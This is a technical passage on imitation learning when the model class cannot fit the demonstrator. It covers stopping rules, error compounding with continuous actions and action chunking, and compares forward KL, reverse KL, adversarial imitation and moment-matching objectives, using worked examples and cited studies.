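An imitator that cannot match the demonstrator can also limit its losses by stopping. In *Learning When to Stop*, Goel, Pei and Wang study a learner that must act in a new environment. Its recordings show the demonstrator's states and actions in the training environment, but only the states in the new one. For example, dashcam footage from another city shows where people drove but not how they moved the steering wheel.

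The SeqRejectron algorithm runs a base policy alongside a small set of other policies, called validators, and stops as soon as any validator would act differently. If the policy class contains the demonstrator's policy and all policies are deterministic, the validators are chosen from the policies that fit the training recordings perfectly. The demonstrator's policy is one of these, and the algorithm should stop before the base policy departs from it.

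The number of validators needed does not depend on the horizon or the size of the class. Suppose we draw 19 validators and one challenger at random from the same distribution over policies. By symmetry, the challenger disagrees with the base policy before any validator does in at most one run in twenty. The researchers combine this with a game-theoretic argument to show that a single way of drawing validators works about equally well against every possible challenger, including the demonstrator's policy.

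In the misspecified case, there may be no policy in the class that fits the recordings perfectly. The algorithm therefore uses the policy that departs from the demonstrator in the fewest training runs as its base policy, and it penalizes validators that disagree with the recordings instead of excluding them. The guarantee covers only deterministic policies and demonstrators. It depends on Δ, the chance that the best policy in the class ever departs from the demonstrator during a run, measured in whichever of the two environments has the higher chance. With unlimited data, the chance of stopping in the training environment is at most about 2√Δ on average over the random choice of validators, and the same bound holds for the regret before stopping, as a fraction of the maximum loss. If Δ is 0.01, each bound is about 0.21.

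If the environment did not change, the base policy alone would keep the regret within 1% of the maximum loss in this example, with no factor of H. The barrier for step-by-step learners does not rule this out, because this method counts mismatched runs instead of summing per-step losses. But the count is hard to minimize with a neural network, because a small change in the weights usually leaves it unchanged, so gradient descent has no direction to follow.

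Like the error floor, Δ grows with the length of the task. A policy with an independent 0.1% chance of departing from the demonstrator at each step does so at least once in 63% of 1,000-step runs. At that level the bounds exceed 1 and are uninformative. The guarantee is therefore most useful for short tasks, or for tasks where a model can usually reproduce the demonstrator's whole run.

Goel, Pei and Wang tested the approach in LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft landing task, with 30 full recordings made without wind and 30 state-only recordings made with wind. They used a version for random policies, which stops once the accumulated difference between the base policy and a validator passes a threshold. They chose three validators with a heuristic. Over 20 trials with a suitable threshold, the imitator rarely stopped without wind but reliably stopped with it. The experiment shows that the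 stopping rule can detect a change in the environment. It did not test the algorithm for the misspecified case, and the researchers leave an efficient implementation of that algorithm to future work.

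## Exponential error growth with continuous actions, and what limits it

With a finite set of actions, such as tokens or moves in a game, the classical bound on an imitator's loss grows with the square of the horizon, H. With continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, the loss can grow exponentially with H, even if the model class contains the demonstrator's policy. Whether the growth is exponential depends largely on how the system responds to small deviations while the imitator is in control. Engineers can influence the growth through the type of policy they train and how they record demonstrations.

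### Why exact matching fails

If the demonstrator turns the steering wheel by 2.31 degrees and the imitator turns it by 2.30, the step counts as a mismatch, even though a passenger would not notice the difference. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives an example in which such mismatches are unavoidable. The demonstrator's action is an unknown function of a single number between 0 and 1, and the function has a limited slope. A learner can estimate the function to within about 1/n from n noiseless examples, but the expected zero-one error, the share of actions that do not match exactly, remains 1 for every n.

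The guarantees for discrete actions are then uninformative. The mismatch rate in the quadratic bound is 1, and two deterministic policies that always differ slightly have the maximum total variation and squared Hellinger distance. Under misspecification, the error floor can therefore reach its maximum, so the agnostic guarantee is uninformative even with an approximation factor of 1.

These distances are so large because they allow for any reward function, including one that rewards only an angle of exactly 2.31 degrees. Simchowitz and colleagues exclude such rewards by considering only costs between 0 and 1 per step that change little when the state or action changes a little. Their training error is the typical size of the gap between the two policies' actions in the demonstrator's states, added up over the steps. Rounding all angles to the nearest degree would make exact matches possible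 again, but the system can amplify the rounding error like any other error.

### Incremental stability

A system is incrementally stable if the effect of a small disturbance dies out over time. The exponential version of this property compares two runs of the same system, with states x and x′ and actions u and u′. It requires constants C ≥ 1 and ρ < 1 such that, at every step t,

|x_{t+1} − x′_{t+1}| ≤ C ρ^t |x_1 − x′_1| + C Σ_{k=1}^{t} ρ^{t−k} |u_k − u′_k|

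The constant C allows deviations to grow temporarily, and ρ sets how fast they shrink afterwards. If C = 1 and ρ = 0.9, a difference of 1 cm in the starting position falls to 0.35 cm after ten steps. If there is an action error of 1 cm at every step, the total deviation never exceeds 10 cm.

A system is open-loop stable if this holds for fixed sequences of actions, with no policy reacting to the state. It is closed-loop stable if it holds under a particular policy. A broom balanced on a hand is unstable in open loop, but a skilled person can stabilize it in closed loop. Many robot arms have a fast low-level controller that moves the arm to whatever position the policy requests. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that this controller makes the arm open-loop stable with respect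 to position commands.

Closed-loop stability protects an imitator if it holds with the imitator itself in control. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the deployment error is then at most C(2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the training error, where L limits how steeply the imitator's action changes with the state. This multiplier does not depend on the horizon, and the bound holds even if the model class does not contain the demonstrator's policy. However, a stable demonstrator does not guarantee a stable imitator, because recordings of a demonstrator who never strays do not show how to recover.

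### When a system amplifies misspecification error

A car on a straight road illustrates the difference. A crosswind pushes the car 1 cm to the right at every step, and the road slopes away from the center, so any distance from the center grows by 5% per step unless the driver corrects it. The demonstrator starts in the center and steers just enough to cancel the wind. If the car were off center, the demonstrator would also steer back by 15% of the distance at each step, but the car is never off center in the recordings.

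Suppose the model class contains only policies that steer in proportion to the distance from the center. At the center they all steer straight ahead, so they make the same error of 1 cm at every recorded step. More recordings neither reduce this error nor help choose among the policies. But the policies behave very differently on the road, because each step multiplies the distance from the center by 1.05 minus the share of that distance the imitator steers back, and the wind then adds 1 cm.

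| Share steered back | Growth factor | After 50 steps | After 100 steps | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 0.90 | 9.9 cm | 10 cm | 10 cm |
| 5% | 1.00 | 50 cm | 1 m | 2 m |
| None | 1.05 | 2.1 m | 26 m | 3.5 km |

With a factor of 0.90, the effect of each error fades and the distance levels off at 10 cm, but with a factor of 1.05 the effect keeps growing and the car soon leaves the road.

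If the model class contained the demonstrator's policy, more data could reduce the 1 cm error, and all the distances in the table would shrink in proportion. Even then, with growth of 5% per step, if the error were cut to 1 mm, the car would take only about 47 more steps to reach the same distance.

### Exponential growth in a stable system

In the car example, the road itself pushes the car away from the center. Simchowitz and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that exponential growth is also possible when the system is stable both on its own and with the demonstrator in control. They construct a family of tasks for which a learner can achieve a training error of order e. Yet for every learner in the group that the theorem covers, at least one task in the family has a deployment error of at least

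constant × min(1.05^H · e, 1/(ML²))

Here L limits how steep the imitator's policy can be, and M limits how curved it can be. The factor 1.05^H is about 11 for 50 steps, 132 for 100 steps and 17,300 for 200 steps. If e is 0.0001, the product 1.05^H · e is about 0.001, 0.013 and 1.7 for those step counts, although the cap of 1/(ML²) may apply sooner.

This bound holds when the demonstrator's policy is inside the model class, so e shrinks toward zero as the number of recordings grows. In tasks where e is proportional to 1/n, keeping 1.05^H · e constant as the task lengthens from 50 to 200 steps takes about 1,500 times as many recordings. Misspecification adds an error that more recordings cannot reduce, and the same systems can amplify it in the same way.

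The proof uses two systems that a learner cannot distinguish using the recordings. The version below uses one of the parameter values the proof allows. Each system's state has two coordinates, x and y, and the policy chooses two inputs, u and v.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next x | 1.4x + 0.6y + u | −0.9x + 0.6y + u |
| Next y | −0.6x + 0.2y + v | 0.2y + v |
| Demonstrator's u | −1.4x − 0.6y | 0.9x − 0.6y |
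| Demonstrator's v | 0.6x | 0 |

Both systems are stable without any control, and each remains stable when its own demonstrator controls it. In recordings that start at x = 0, x stays at 0, both demonstrators choose u = −0.6y and v = 0, and y shrinks to a fifth of its value at each step. The two systems produce identical recordings, so the learner cannot determine from them which system it will control.

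An imitator that copies u = −0.6y also needs some response to x, even if it never had to respond to x in training. Suppose it uses u = ax − 0.6y. Each step then multiplies x by 1.4 + a in System A and by a − 0.9 in System B. Setting a to −1.4 removes any deviation in one step in System A but multiplies it by −2.3 per step in System B. The best compromise is a = −0.25, which makes the deviation grow by 15% per step in both systems. After 50 steps, it is about 1,100 times as large.

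Doing nothing would be safe in both systems. In System A, an increase in x lowers y, which then pulls x back toward zero. Copying the demonstrator's response to y cancels this pull. The imitator therefore cannot copy the demonstrator closely and also keep both possible systems stable.

The amplification also needs an initial error. In the full construction, half the runs start in a separate region where the demonstrator's action follows a complicated curve that the learner can estimate only to within about e. The imitator's error there moves x away from zero at the next step, and x then grows.

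The argument depends on what the recordings contain, so it also applies to offline reinforcement learning from the same recordings, even if the learner knows the cost function. Theorem 2 shows that the large errors occur in a constant fraction of runs, so the average is not just the result of a few rare runs with very large errors. A learner that knew how the system responds to actions could avoid the problem by considering only policies that keep the system stable, though the search might take too much computation.

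Theorem 1 covers only smooth policies that use just the current state and whose random noise, if any, does not depend on the state. The cap also falls quickly as the policies become more flexible. It is 0.001 when L = M = 10, so the bound may guarantee only a small loss for a flexible neural network. The theorem describes a worst case, and Foster and colleagues saw no exponential error growth in Walker2d, despite its continuous actions.

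Simchowitz and colleagues use a one-dimensional system to show why the restrictions on the policy matter. From state x, action u leads to either 1.05x + u or −1.05x + u, and the sign is unknown to the learner. (The growth factor can be any number above 1.) Every smooth deterministic policy that uses only the current state amplifies deviations in at least one of these cases. But a policy that alternates between u = −1.05x and u = 1.05x increases the deviation by a factor of at most 2.1 and cancels it within two steps. A policy with memory can identify the sign from a single step.

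A policy can also flip a coin at each step to choose between these two actions. The chance that it has not cancelled the deviation after ten steps is about one in a thousand, but the deviation is then about 1,700 times as large. Theorem 3 covers a broad group of smooth random policies and uses an error measure that gives more weight to large errors. The error can still grow exponentially, up to a level that falls more slowly than e as the number of recordings increases, but the large errors may occur only in rare runs.

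### Unstable systems and spread-out data

If the system is unstable on its own, changing the type of policy is not enough. Theorem 4 shows that for every method that learns only from recordings, including those that produce random policies or policies with memory, there is a task on which the deployment error is at least a constant times the smaller of 2^H · e and 1. If e is one in a million, 2^H · e exceeds 1 after 20 steps. The demonstrator keeps the system stable in these tasks, so the recordings don't show the instability. The construction needs many state dimensions, about 61 for a task of 1,000 steps. In one dimension, strategies like the coin flip can still help.

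Recordings that cover more states can prevent this growth. Theorem 5 assumes that the demonstrator keeps the system stable, though the system need not be stable on its own, and that the recorded states have a smooth, spread-out distribution. For smooth deterministic policies, the deployment error of ordinary behavior cloning is then at most about a constant times H times the training error, plus a small term for rare states. The constant can be large because it includes C²/(1 − ρ)², which is 100 when C = 1 and ρ = 0.9.

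This theorem can apply even when the model class does not contain the demonstrator's policy, but the training error, summed over the whole run, must stay below a fixed threshold. In the realizable case, more recordings can bring the error below that threshold. Under misspecification, a constant error at each step adds up to more than the threshold once the task is long enough, and the guarantee no longer applies.

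### Noise and derivative supervision

One way to make the recordings cover more states is to add random noise to the demonstrator's actions as the system executes them. The recordings then include the demonstrator's responses to small displacements. The noise enters through the same controls as the imitator's future errors, so it tends to push the system in the same directions those errors would. Zhang and colleagues show that the noise therefore doesn't have to reach every possible state.

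In the car example, noise would scatter the car evenly around the center. The policy with the lowest squared error would then steer the car back by 15% of its distance from the center. It would still fail to cancel the wind, but the car would stay within 10 cm of the center. Noise can therefore limit the effect of a misspecification error even when it cannot remove the error.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on two simulated walking robots, HalfCheetah and Humanoid. In HalfCheetah, strong enough noise improved performance about as much as more complex interactive methods, such as DAgger, which repeatedly consult the demonstrator. In Humanoid, the interactive methods sometimes did worse than noise, partly because the early imitators reached unhelpful states. The researchers conclude that an imitator can learn to recover without repeatedly consulting the demonstrator. The demonstrator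 must still be able to keep the system stable despite the noise, and adding noise to the steering of a real car could be dangerous.

Another approach is to train the model to match both the demonstrator's action and its derivative, meaning how the action changes with the state. Simchowitz and colleagues cite Taylor series imitation learning, a method of this kind by Pfrommer and colleagues (2022). In the car example, the derivative would directly show that the demonstrator steers back by 15% of the distance. However, human recordings don't contain such derivatives, and Zhang and colleagues list the method among those that need either repeated access to the demonstrator or knowledge of the system.

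### Diffusion policies and training choices

A diffusion policy generates an action by using a neural network to refine random noise in several steps. Engineers usually choose these policies because the policies can represent several distinct ways to perform a task. Simchowitz and colleagues suggest that diffusion policies may also help with a demonstrator who always acts the same way, because their randomness can depend on the state, which Theorem 1 does not cover.

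One experiment compared several methods on the stable but difficult system from the proof. A standard network trained with squared error accumulated large deviations. A diffusion policy did better, and it improved further when it executed four or eight actions at a time. Purely random actions caused larger errors than the learned policies at first but smaller ones eventually, because the system's own stability kept the errors from accumulating.

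In one training run of the standard network, the error on held-out demonstrations fell while the error on deployment rose. Choosing a model by its prediction error can therefore favor a worse controller. Simchowitz and colleagues cite a finding by Block and colleagues (2023) that the choice of optimizer, the algorithm that adjusts the network's weights, can also affect performance on deployment.

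### Action chunking and its stability assumption

Action chunking means predicting a sequence of actions and executing several of them before using a new observation. Zhang and colleagues prove that sufficiently long chunks prevent exponential error growth if the system is open-loop stable. Within a chunk, the imitator does not react to its own deviations, so the system has time to damp them.

As a rough illustration, suppose the imitator's reaction at the start of each chunk can multiply an existing deviation by 20, and the system then reduces it by 10% per step. Over a chunk of 29 steps, the system reduces the deviation by a factor of slightly more than 20, so the deviation shrinks from one chunk to the next. With shorter chunks, it could grow. Chunking would not help in the car example, because the road amplifies any deviation the imitator fails to correct.

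*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested how common this kind of stability is in 12 simulated robot-arm tasks. Goyal altered one action by roughly the policy's usual error, replayed the remaining actions and measured the deviation over the next 24 steps. A state counted as stable if the deviation at least halved over those steps, according to a fitted trend, and the result was statistically clear. Only 0 to 5.5% of states met this standard, depending on the task and the source of the states. Between 3% and 31% were clearly unstable, meaning the deviation at least doubled, and the rest were neither.

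Errors may still shrink slowly in some of the remaining states. But if a deviation takes more than 24 steps to halve, the 20-fold reduction in the illustration would take more than 100 steps, and the policies in these tests planned at most 24 actions at a time. When Goyal measured over only eight steps, 40% to 85% of states were unstable, because deviations typically rose quickly and then leveled off. The result, from a single-author preprint, casts doubt on the theory's assumption for these tasks and suggests that many errors persist at a limited size instead of growing exponentially. Goyal introduced only one error at a time, so the experiment does not show how errors add up over several chunks.

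### Does compounding error explain the benefit of chunking?

Chunking could also work by reducing misspecification. Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?*, describe a task in which people pause for several steps after reaching a drawer handle, perhaps to check their grip. The scene hardly changes during the pause, so a policy that uses only the current image can't tell how long it has waited. It can only move with some probability at each step, so the human's policy is outside its model class. A policy that plans a whole sequence of actions can include the pause, so chunking enlarges the model class.

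Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, tested this explanation against compounding error in four simulated tasks. Each policy planned 15 actions from the latest two images, and the team varied how many the robot executed before planning again. Policies trained on human demonstrations succeeded most often when the robot executed several actions before replanning. The team then replaced the human demonstrators with programs whose actions depended only on information available to the policy, and success was highest when the robot replanned at or near every step. In a furniture-assembly task, adding human-like pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program made it useful again to execute more actions before replanning.

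In the same task, Zeng and colleagues tried to reduce compounding error directly. With 100 demonstrations from the program without pauses, executing four actions at a time worked best, which suggests that compounding error mattered. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 200 to 1,000 only slightly favored executing fewer actions at a time. Three rounds of corrections, in which the demonstrator took over after the imitator went wrong, also had little effect on the best number of actions to execute at a time. With the program that paused, the corrections fixed missed insertions, but the robot still got stuck repeating alignment movements.

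Lazzati and colleagues find a larger role for compounding error. Across the 90 tasks in Libero-90, how much chunking helped had little relation to how much the demonstrator's actions depended on the past. On several tasks, a policy that used only the current observation predicted the demonstrator's actions about as well as one that used older observations, yet chunking still greatly improved the success rate.

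Their theory gives a possible reason. It assumes that the system passes on deviations without amplifying them, and that the imitator's reaction to a deviation is at most as large as the deviation. If the imitator reacts at every step, the deviation can double each time, growing by a factor of 2^H over H steps. If it plans a chunk of k actions from one observation, each action can add as much as the deviation at the start of the chunk. The chunk then multiplies the deviation by at most k + 1, and the whole run multiplies it by about (k + 1)^(H/k). For 100 steps, 2^H is about 10³⁰, compared with 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for chunks of 10 and 2,600 for chunks of 50. These factors are worst cases, and chunking helps only if the imitator can predict later actions about as accurately as immediate ones.

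The same bound applies to a delayed policy, which chooses a new action at every step but bases it on an observation from k steps earlier. The advantage therefore comes from using older observations, in which less error has accumulated, rather than from making fewer decisions. The table shows average success rates, using the best setting for the chunked and delayed policies. The policy with random delays uses the trained chunking model but picks a different delay at each step.

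| Benchmark | Current observation only | Chunks | Fixed delay | Random delays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libero-90 | 68.9% | 89.2% | 94.0% | 93.6% |
| Libero-10 | 19.8% | 88.7% | 86.8% | 88.5% |
| Robomimic Can | 83.7% | 97.2% | 93.5% | 96.7% |
| Robomimic Tool Hang | 28.0% | 75.2% | 51.6% | 71.8% |

A fixed delay accounts for most of the benefit on the Libero benchmarks but only about half on Tool Hang, where the robot hangs a tool on a frame. Random delays provide most of the rest. Lazzati and colleagues attribute this to an effect similar to combining several models, because a chunking model learns to predict the same action from observations of different ages.

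The two studies may disagree partly because they used different amounts of data. Libero provides 50 demonstrations per task, and Zeng and colleagues also found that compounding error mattered in their smallest dataset, which had 100. They suggest the same explanation for Zhang and colleagues' finding that chunking helped on Tool Hang even when the demonstrator's actions depended only on the current state. On this evidence, chunking reduces both misspecification and compounding error, and its effect on misspecification may matter more when data are plentiful.

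If missing history is the main problem, giving the policy more history should reduce the need for chunks. Zeng and colleagues found this in all four simulated tasks. In the furniture task, with 1,000 demonstrations from the program that paused, policies given 12 to 20 images reached 93.2% success while executing fewer than four actions at a time. The best policy given two images reached 90.6% while executing six at a time.

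They also tested two tasks on real robots. Success at dispensing a single pill rose from 75% with two images and eight actions at a time to 90% with eight images and two actions. Success at sliding a paper slip into a small bag rose from 80% to 85%. With only 20 trials per setting, these differences could be due to chance. In most settings, success rates were lower with 12 images than with eight, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to needing more data to learn from a longer history.

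## Forward KL, reverse KL or moment matching when no model fits

When the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, forward KL, reverse KL and squared Hellinger distance all lead to the same behavior, given unlimited data and perfect training. If it doesn't, every policy in the class makes some error, and the objective determines which kind.

### One bell curve for two routes

Suppose a driver passes an obstacle at position 0 by steering to −1 or +1 with equal chance, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each. The model can only produce a single bell curve, with a mean and standard deviation that training can adjust.

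The bell curve with the lowest forward KL has the same mean and variance as the driver's actions, which are 0 and 1 + 0.1² = 1.01, so its standard deviation is about 1. About 38% of its actions fall within 0.5 of the obstacle, where the driver almost never goes. More recordings don't help, because the fitted mean still converges to 0. A regression model that outputs one action and minimizes squared error would do worse, since it would steer straight at the obstacle every time.

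Reverse KL is lowest for a bell curve that covers one of the two routes, with a mean of 1 or −1 and a spread of 0.1. Only about three in ten million of its actions fall within 0.5 of the obstacle. *Importance Weighted Score Matching for Diffusion Samplers with Enhanced Mode Coverage* (2025) describes the same contrast for any single bell curve fitted to two well-separated peaks.

| Imitator | Actions within 0.5 of the obstacle | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Squared Hellinger |
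|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, spread 1 | 38% | 1.6 | 18 | 1.02 |
| Mean 1, spread 0.1 | 0.00003% | 99 | 0.69 | 0.59 |

Forward KL averages over the driver's actions. Half of these go left, and the one-sided imitator gives them almost no probability, so its forward KL is 99 nats (the unit of KL with natural logarithms). Reverse KL averages over the imitator's actions. It is high for the wide bell curve, which often produces actions the driver almost never takes. Researchers call forward KL mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking, where a mode is a peak in a distribution. According to *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF* (2025), supervised fine-tuning of language models minimizes forward KL, while reinforcement learning from human feedback is closer to minimizing reverse KL.

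Dropping a mode adds little to the reverse KL. If the imitator copies one route exactly and the driver takes that route with probability w, the reverse KL is −ln w, which is 0.69 for an even split. If the driver goes right 90% of the time, the reverse KL is 0.11 for an imitator that always goes right and 2.3 for one that always goes left. But these two policies are separate local minima, and the reverse KL is much higher between them, so gradient descent that starts near the left route may converge to the rarer behavior.

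### When the dropped behavior matters

The one-sided imitator is harmless because either route avoids the obstacle. Suppose instead that a human operator asks for help in 1% of decisions and otherwise continues alone. For an imitator that never asks, the reverse KL is ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 nats per decision, while the forward KL is infinite. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators to produce varied outputs, states the general rule that an outcome the model never produces contributes nothing to reverse KL, however often it occurs in the target distribution.

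The reverse KL adds up over a long task, reaching 1 nat over 100 independent decisions. The operator would ask at least once in 63% of such runs. But the reverse KL depends only on how often the operator asks, not on the consequences of not asking, so it would still be 0.01 nats per decision if a missed request led to a crash.

Forward KL is infinite if the imitator never asks, but it gives less protection than that suggests. If the operator asks in 1% of decisions, an imitator that asks once in a million decisions, 10,000 times too rarely, has a forward KL of only 0.08 nats. And if the model cannot detect the situations that lead the operator to ask, minimizing forward KL produces an imitator that asks at random 1% of the time, which matches how often the operator asks but not when.

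### A family of divergences

Both directions of KL belong to a family called f-divergences. If p is the demonstrator's distribution and q the imitator's, an f-divergence has the form

D_f(p, q) = Σ q(x) · f(p(x)/q(x))

where f is a convex function with f(1) = 0. Choosing f(u) = u log u gives forward KL, −log u gives reverse KL, ½|u − 1| gives total variation and (√u − 1)² gives squared Hellinger distance. Another member is Jensen-Shannon divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two and always stays finite.

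Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, used this family to argue for reverse KL when people solve a task in several ways. In one of their examples, the demonstrator chooses between actions a and b with equal probability. The model class has three policies: one always takes a, one always takes b, and a mixed policy takes each with a small probability and otherwise takes a third action, c. If the mixed policy takes a and b 1% of the time each, it takes c 98% of the time, yet it has the lowest forward KL, at 3.9 nats. The other two policies have infinite forward KL because each omits an action the demonstrator takes. Reverse KL is 0.69 nats for those two and infinite for the mixed policy. By Jensen-Shannon divergence, the mixed policy is the best of the three only if it takes c less than half the time.

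The same pattern appeared in a three-by-three grid whose center square is undesirable. The demonstrator went around the center on either side. The policy with the lowest reverse KL also went around, but the policies with the lowest forward KL and the lowest Jensen-Shannon divergence headed for the center.

These small examples show a preference for one mode when the researchers can compute every divergence exactly. Their tests on simulated robots don't extend the result, because the demonstrators were trained programs with a single way of moving. The researchers also had to mix some of the true reward, which an imitator normally wouldn't have, into training to make the methods converge reliably.

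### Adversarial imitation

Reverse KL is harder to minimize than forward KL. Computing it exactly requires running the imitator and finding the probability that the demonstrator would have taken each of its actions. We can read these probabilities from a teacher model, but a person can hardly tell whether they would have taken the imitator's action 2% or 0.2% of the time, and that difference changes the log ratio by 2.3 nats.

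Adversarial imitation avoids the question by estimating the ratio between the two distributions from samples. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the loop:

1. Run the current imitator and record the states it visits and the actions it takes.
2. Train a classifier to tell the imitator's state-action pairs from the demonstrator's.
3. Convert the classifier's output into a reward for each pair, and use reinforcement learning to improve the imitator.

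The output of an ideal classifier can be converted to r, the demonstrator's frequency for a pair divided by the imitator's. Choosing a divergence then means choosing a reward function of r. For reverse KL the reward is log r, so it is 2.3 for a pair that the demonstrator produces ten times as often as the imitator, and −2.3 for a pair that the imitator produces ten times as often as the demonstrator. Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning (GAIL), the best-known method of this kind, uses Jensen-Shannon divergence and a reward of log(r/(1 + r)). Its rewards for the same two pairs are −0.1 and −2.4, so the imitator mainly learns to avoid what the demonstrator rarely does.

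Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, added a forward-KL version of adversarial imitation to find out why adversarial methods outperformed behavior cloning. The advantage could have come from mode-seeking, or from comparing which states the learner and the demonstrator visit, whereas behavior cloning compares only their actions in the demonstrator's states. If mode-seeking were the reason, the forward-KL version should have lost the advantage.

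With four demonstrations in HalfCheetah, the forward-KL method scored 7,924 and the reverse-KL method 8,043, while behavior cloning scored −62. The pattern was similar on three other robots and with up to 32 demonstrations. Matching the visited states therefore explains most of the gain in these tasks. The demonstrators were again trained programs, and Ghasemipour and colleagues acknowledge that judging the value of mode-seeking would require demonstrators who act in several distinct ways.

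The tests also made behavior cloning look especially weak because the researchers kept only every twentieth step of each demonstration. In *Of Moments and Matching*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) used a different simulator and trained behavior cloning on 25 demonstrations. It scored 2,083 on a version of HalfCheetah, compared with the demonstrator's 2,154.

Another weakness of estimating a divergence from samples is that a classifier or similar model yields only a lower bound on the true divergence, as Ke and colleagues explain. A low estimate therefore does not prove that the imitator is close to the demonstrator. The problem can be severe for reverse KL, because the quantity the model has to learn can be arbitrarily large where the demonstrator rarely goes.

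Adversarial methods also need many runs of the imitator, and experiments have repeatedly found that starting from a policy trained by behavior cloning does little to reduce that number. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, explain this theoretically with a regret bound that has one term for the initial policy's error and another for the initial reward's error. Behavior cloning reduces the policy term, but the reward still starts out random, and training on it can quickly ruin a good policy.

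Their remedy also takes its initial reward from behavior cloning. If the demonstrator's probability of choosing an action rises exponentially with the action's long-term value, the logarithm of that probability can replace the true reward, because both rank all policies in the same way. The analysis doesn't restrict which policies the learner can represent. Under misspecification, the clone's error could carry over into the substitute reward. In the obstacle example, the wide bell curve is highest at 0, so the initial reward would be highest for driving into the obstacle, and later runs would have to correct it.

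### Moment matching as a game against a critic

In moment matching, the designer chooses a set of functions that each assign a number to a state and action. A moment is the average of such a function over a policy's behavior. Training is a game in which a critic picks the function whose average differs most between the imitator and the demonstrator, and the learner adjusts the policy to reduce that difference. If the set contains the true reward function, the imitator's average reward per step can't fall short of the demonstrator's by more than the largest difference.

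In the obstacle example, three possible functions give these averages:

| Function | Driver | Mean 0, spread 1 | Mean 1, spread 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering position | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Steering position squared | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 1 if within 0.5 of the obstacle, otherwise 0 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.00 |

A critic that uses only the position and its square measures no difference between the wide bell curve and the driver, because minimizing forward KL over bell curves means matching exactly the averages of these two functions. A critic that uses the squared position and the obstacle function measures no difference between the one-sided imitator and the driver, but it does measure one for the wide imitator. Neither imitator matches the driver on all three functions, and the scale of each function determines how much its mismatch counts.

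The operator who asks for help can be treated the same way. For a function that equals 1 when someone asks for help and 0 otherwise, the difference in averages between the operator and an imitator that never asks is 0.01. If a missed request is 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, the designer can multiply the function by 100, which raises the difference to 1. KL divergence doesn't allow this adjustment. However, the designer has to know in advance that requests for help matter.

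Allowing a richer set of functions doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If the critic may use any function whose value changes by at most 1 per unit of steering, the largest difference equals the optimal-transport distance, which is the average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A policy that always steers to 0 is about 1 unit away from all of the driver's actions, while one that always steers to 1 is about 2 units away from half of them and very close to the rest. Both therefore have an optimal-transport distance of about 1, although only the policy that steers to 0 hits the obstacle. *VFP* (2025) adds an optimal-transport term to a robot policy's training so that the policy covers all the demonstrated modes, but this can work only if the policy can represent several modes.

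Swamy and colleagues tested hand-picked functions on a simulated drone flying through a forest. The demonstrator swerved around trees on either side. Behavior cloning with squared error learned the average of the two swerves, so the drone flew into the tree. The interactive algorithm DAgger also learned the average and did no better. The team then gave the critic the size of the change in heading and a warning signal for imminent crashes. To match the demonstrator, the drone had to turn sharply in either direction whenever the warning was on. Over ten trials, it flew much farther into the forest than the DAgger drone. This was a toy task, and the result depended on an operator who knew which errors were dangerous.

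### How the bounds depend on the horizon

The critic can compare rewards or action values. An action value is a policy's expected total reward after taking a given action in a given state. Swamy and colleagues derive a regret bound for each choice when rewards are at most 1 per step. In these bounds, ε is the largest average gap per step that the critic can find after scaling its functions to a common range, and H is the horizon. Constants are omitted.

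- For rewards, the bound is εH. Regret is a difference in total reward, so adding the gap over H steps is enough.
- For the imitator's action values, compared in the demonstrator's recorded states, the bound is εH². An action value can be as large as H, so an error that looks small after scaling can cost H times as much.
- For the demonstrator's action values, compared in states the imitator reaches, the bound is εμH. Here μ measures recoverability, the most that one wrong action can cost if the demonstrator takes over afterwards.

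A task with a cliff shows the difference between matching rewards and matching the imitator's action values. If the imitator's first action is wrong, it falls over the edge and loses 1 unit of reward at each of 100 steps. Suppose training reduces ε to 0.001. A critic that compares rewards in actual runs counts all 100 lost steps, so the imitator can fall in only 0.1% of runs and its regret is about 0.1. A critic that has only the recordings counts a single wrong action, averaged over 100 steps, so the imitator can fall in 10% of runs and its regret is about 10.

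Matching the demonstrator's action values helps only if the demonstrator can recover from mistakes. In this example, the bound is 0.5 if recovery takes about five steps. But nobody can recover after falling off the cliff, so μ is about 100 and the bound is 10 again. Behavior cloning is one of the methods that compare action values in recorded states, so its bound has the same quadratic form as the classical one. The bound limits the regret that a given ε can cause, but doesn't predict how small training can make ε.

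Reward matching includes the consequences of mistakes in ε but doesn't reduce them. If the imitator can fall at any step, its slip rate must shrink in proportion to 1/H to keep ε constant as the task length H grows. Finding a policy is also harder because the learner has to consider whole sequences of actions. With four possible actions at each of 20 steps, there are about a trillion sequences, compared with 80 separate choices if the learner can treat each step on its own. Some algorithms reduce this search by starting the imitator from demonstrated states.

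Swamy and colleagues assume that the model class contains the demonstrator's policy, so the learner can reduce ε to zero. Under misspecification, ε cannot fall below some positive value, but the bound on regret in terms of ε still holds, and regret grows at most linearly with the horizon. If the best policy in the class has a gap of 0.01 per step on the true reward and no larger gap on any other function, an exact solution of the reward-matching game has a regret of at most 1 over 100 steps and 10 over 1,000.

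DAeQuIL, their practical algorithm for the demonstrator's action values, requires some policy in the class to come close to the demonstrator's moments in whatever states any policy in the class might visit. Solving the game directly requires this closeness only in the states that policy itself visits, but the learner then has to collect new runs after every update.

The objectives also differ in what they need besides the recordings:

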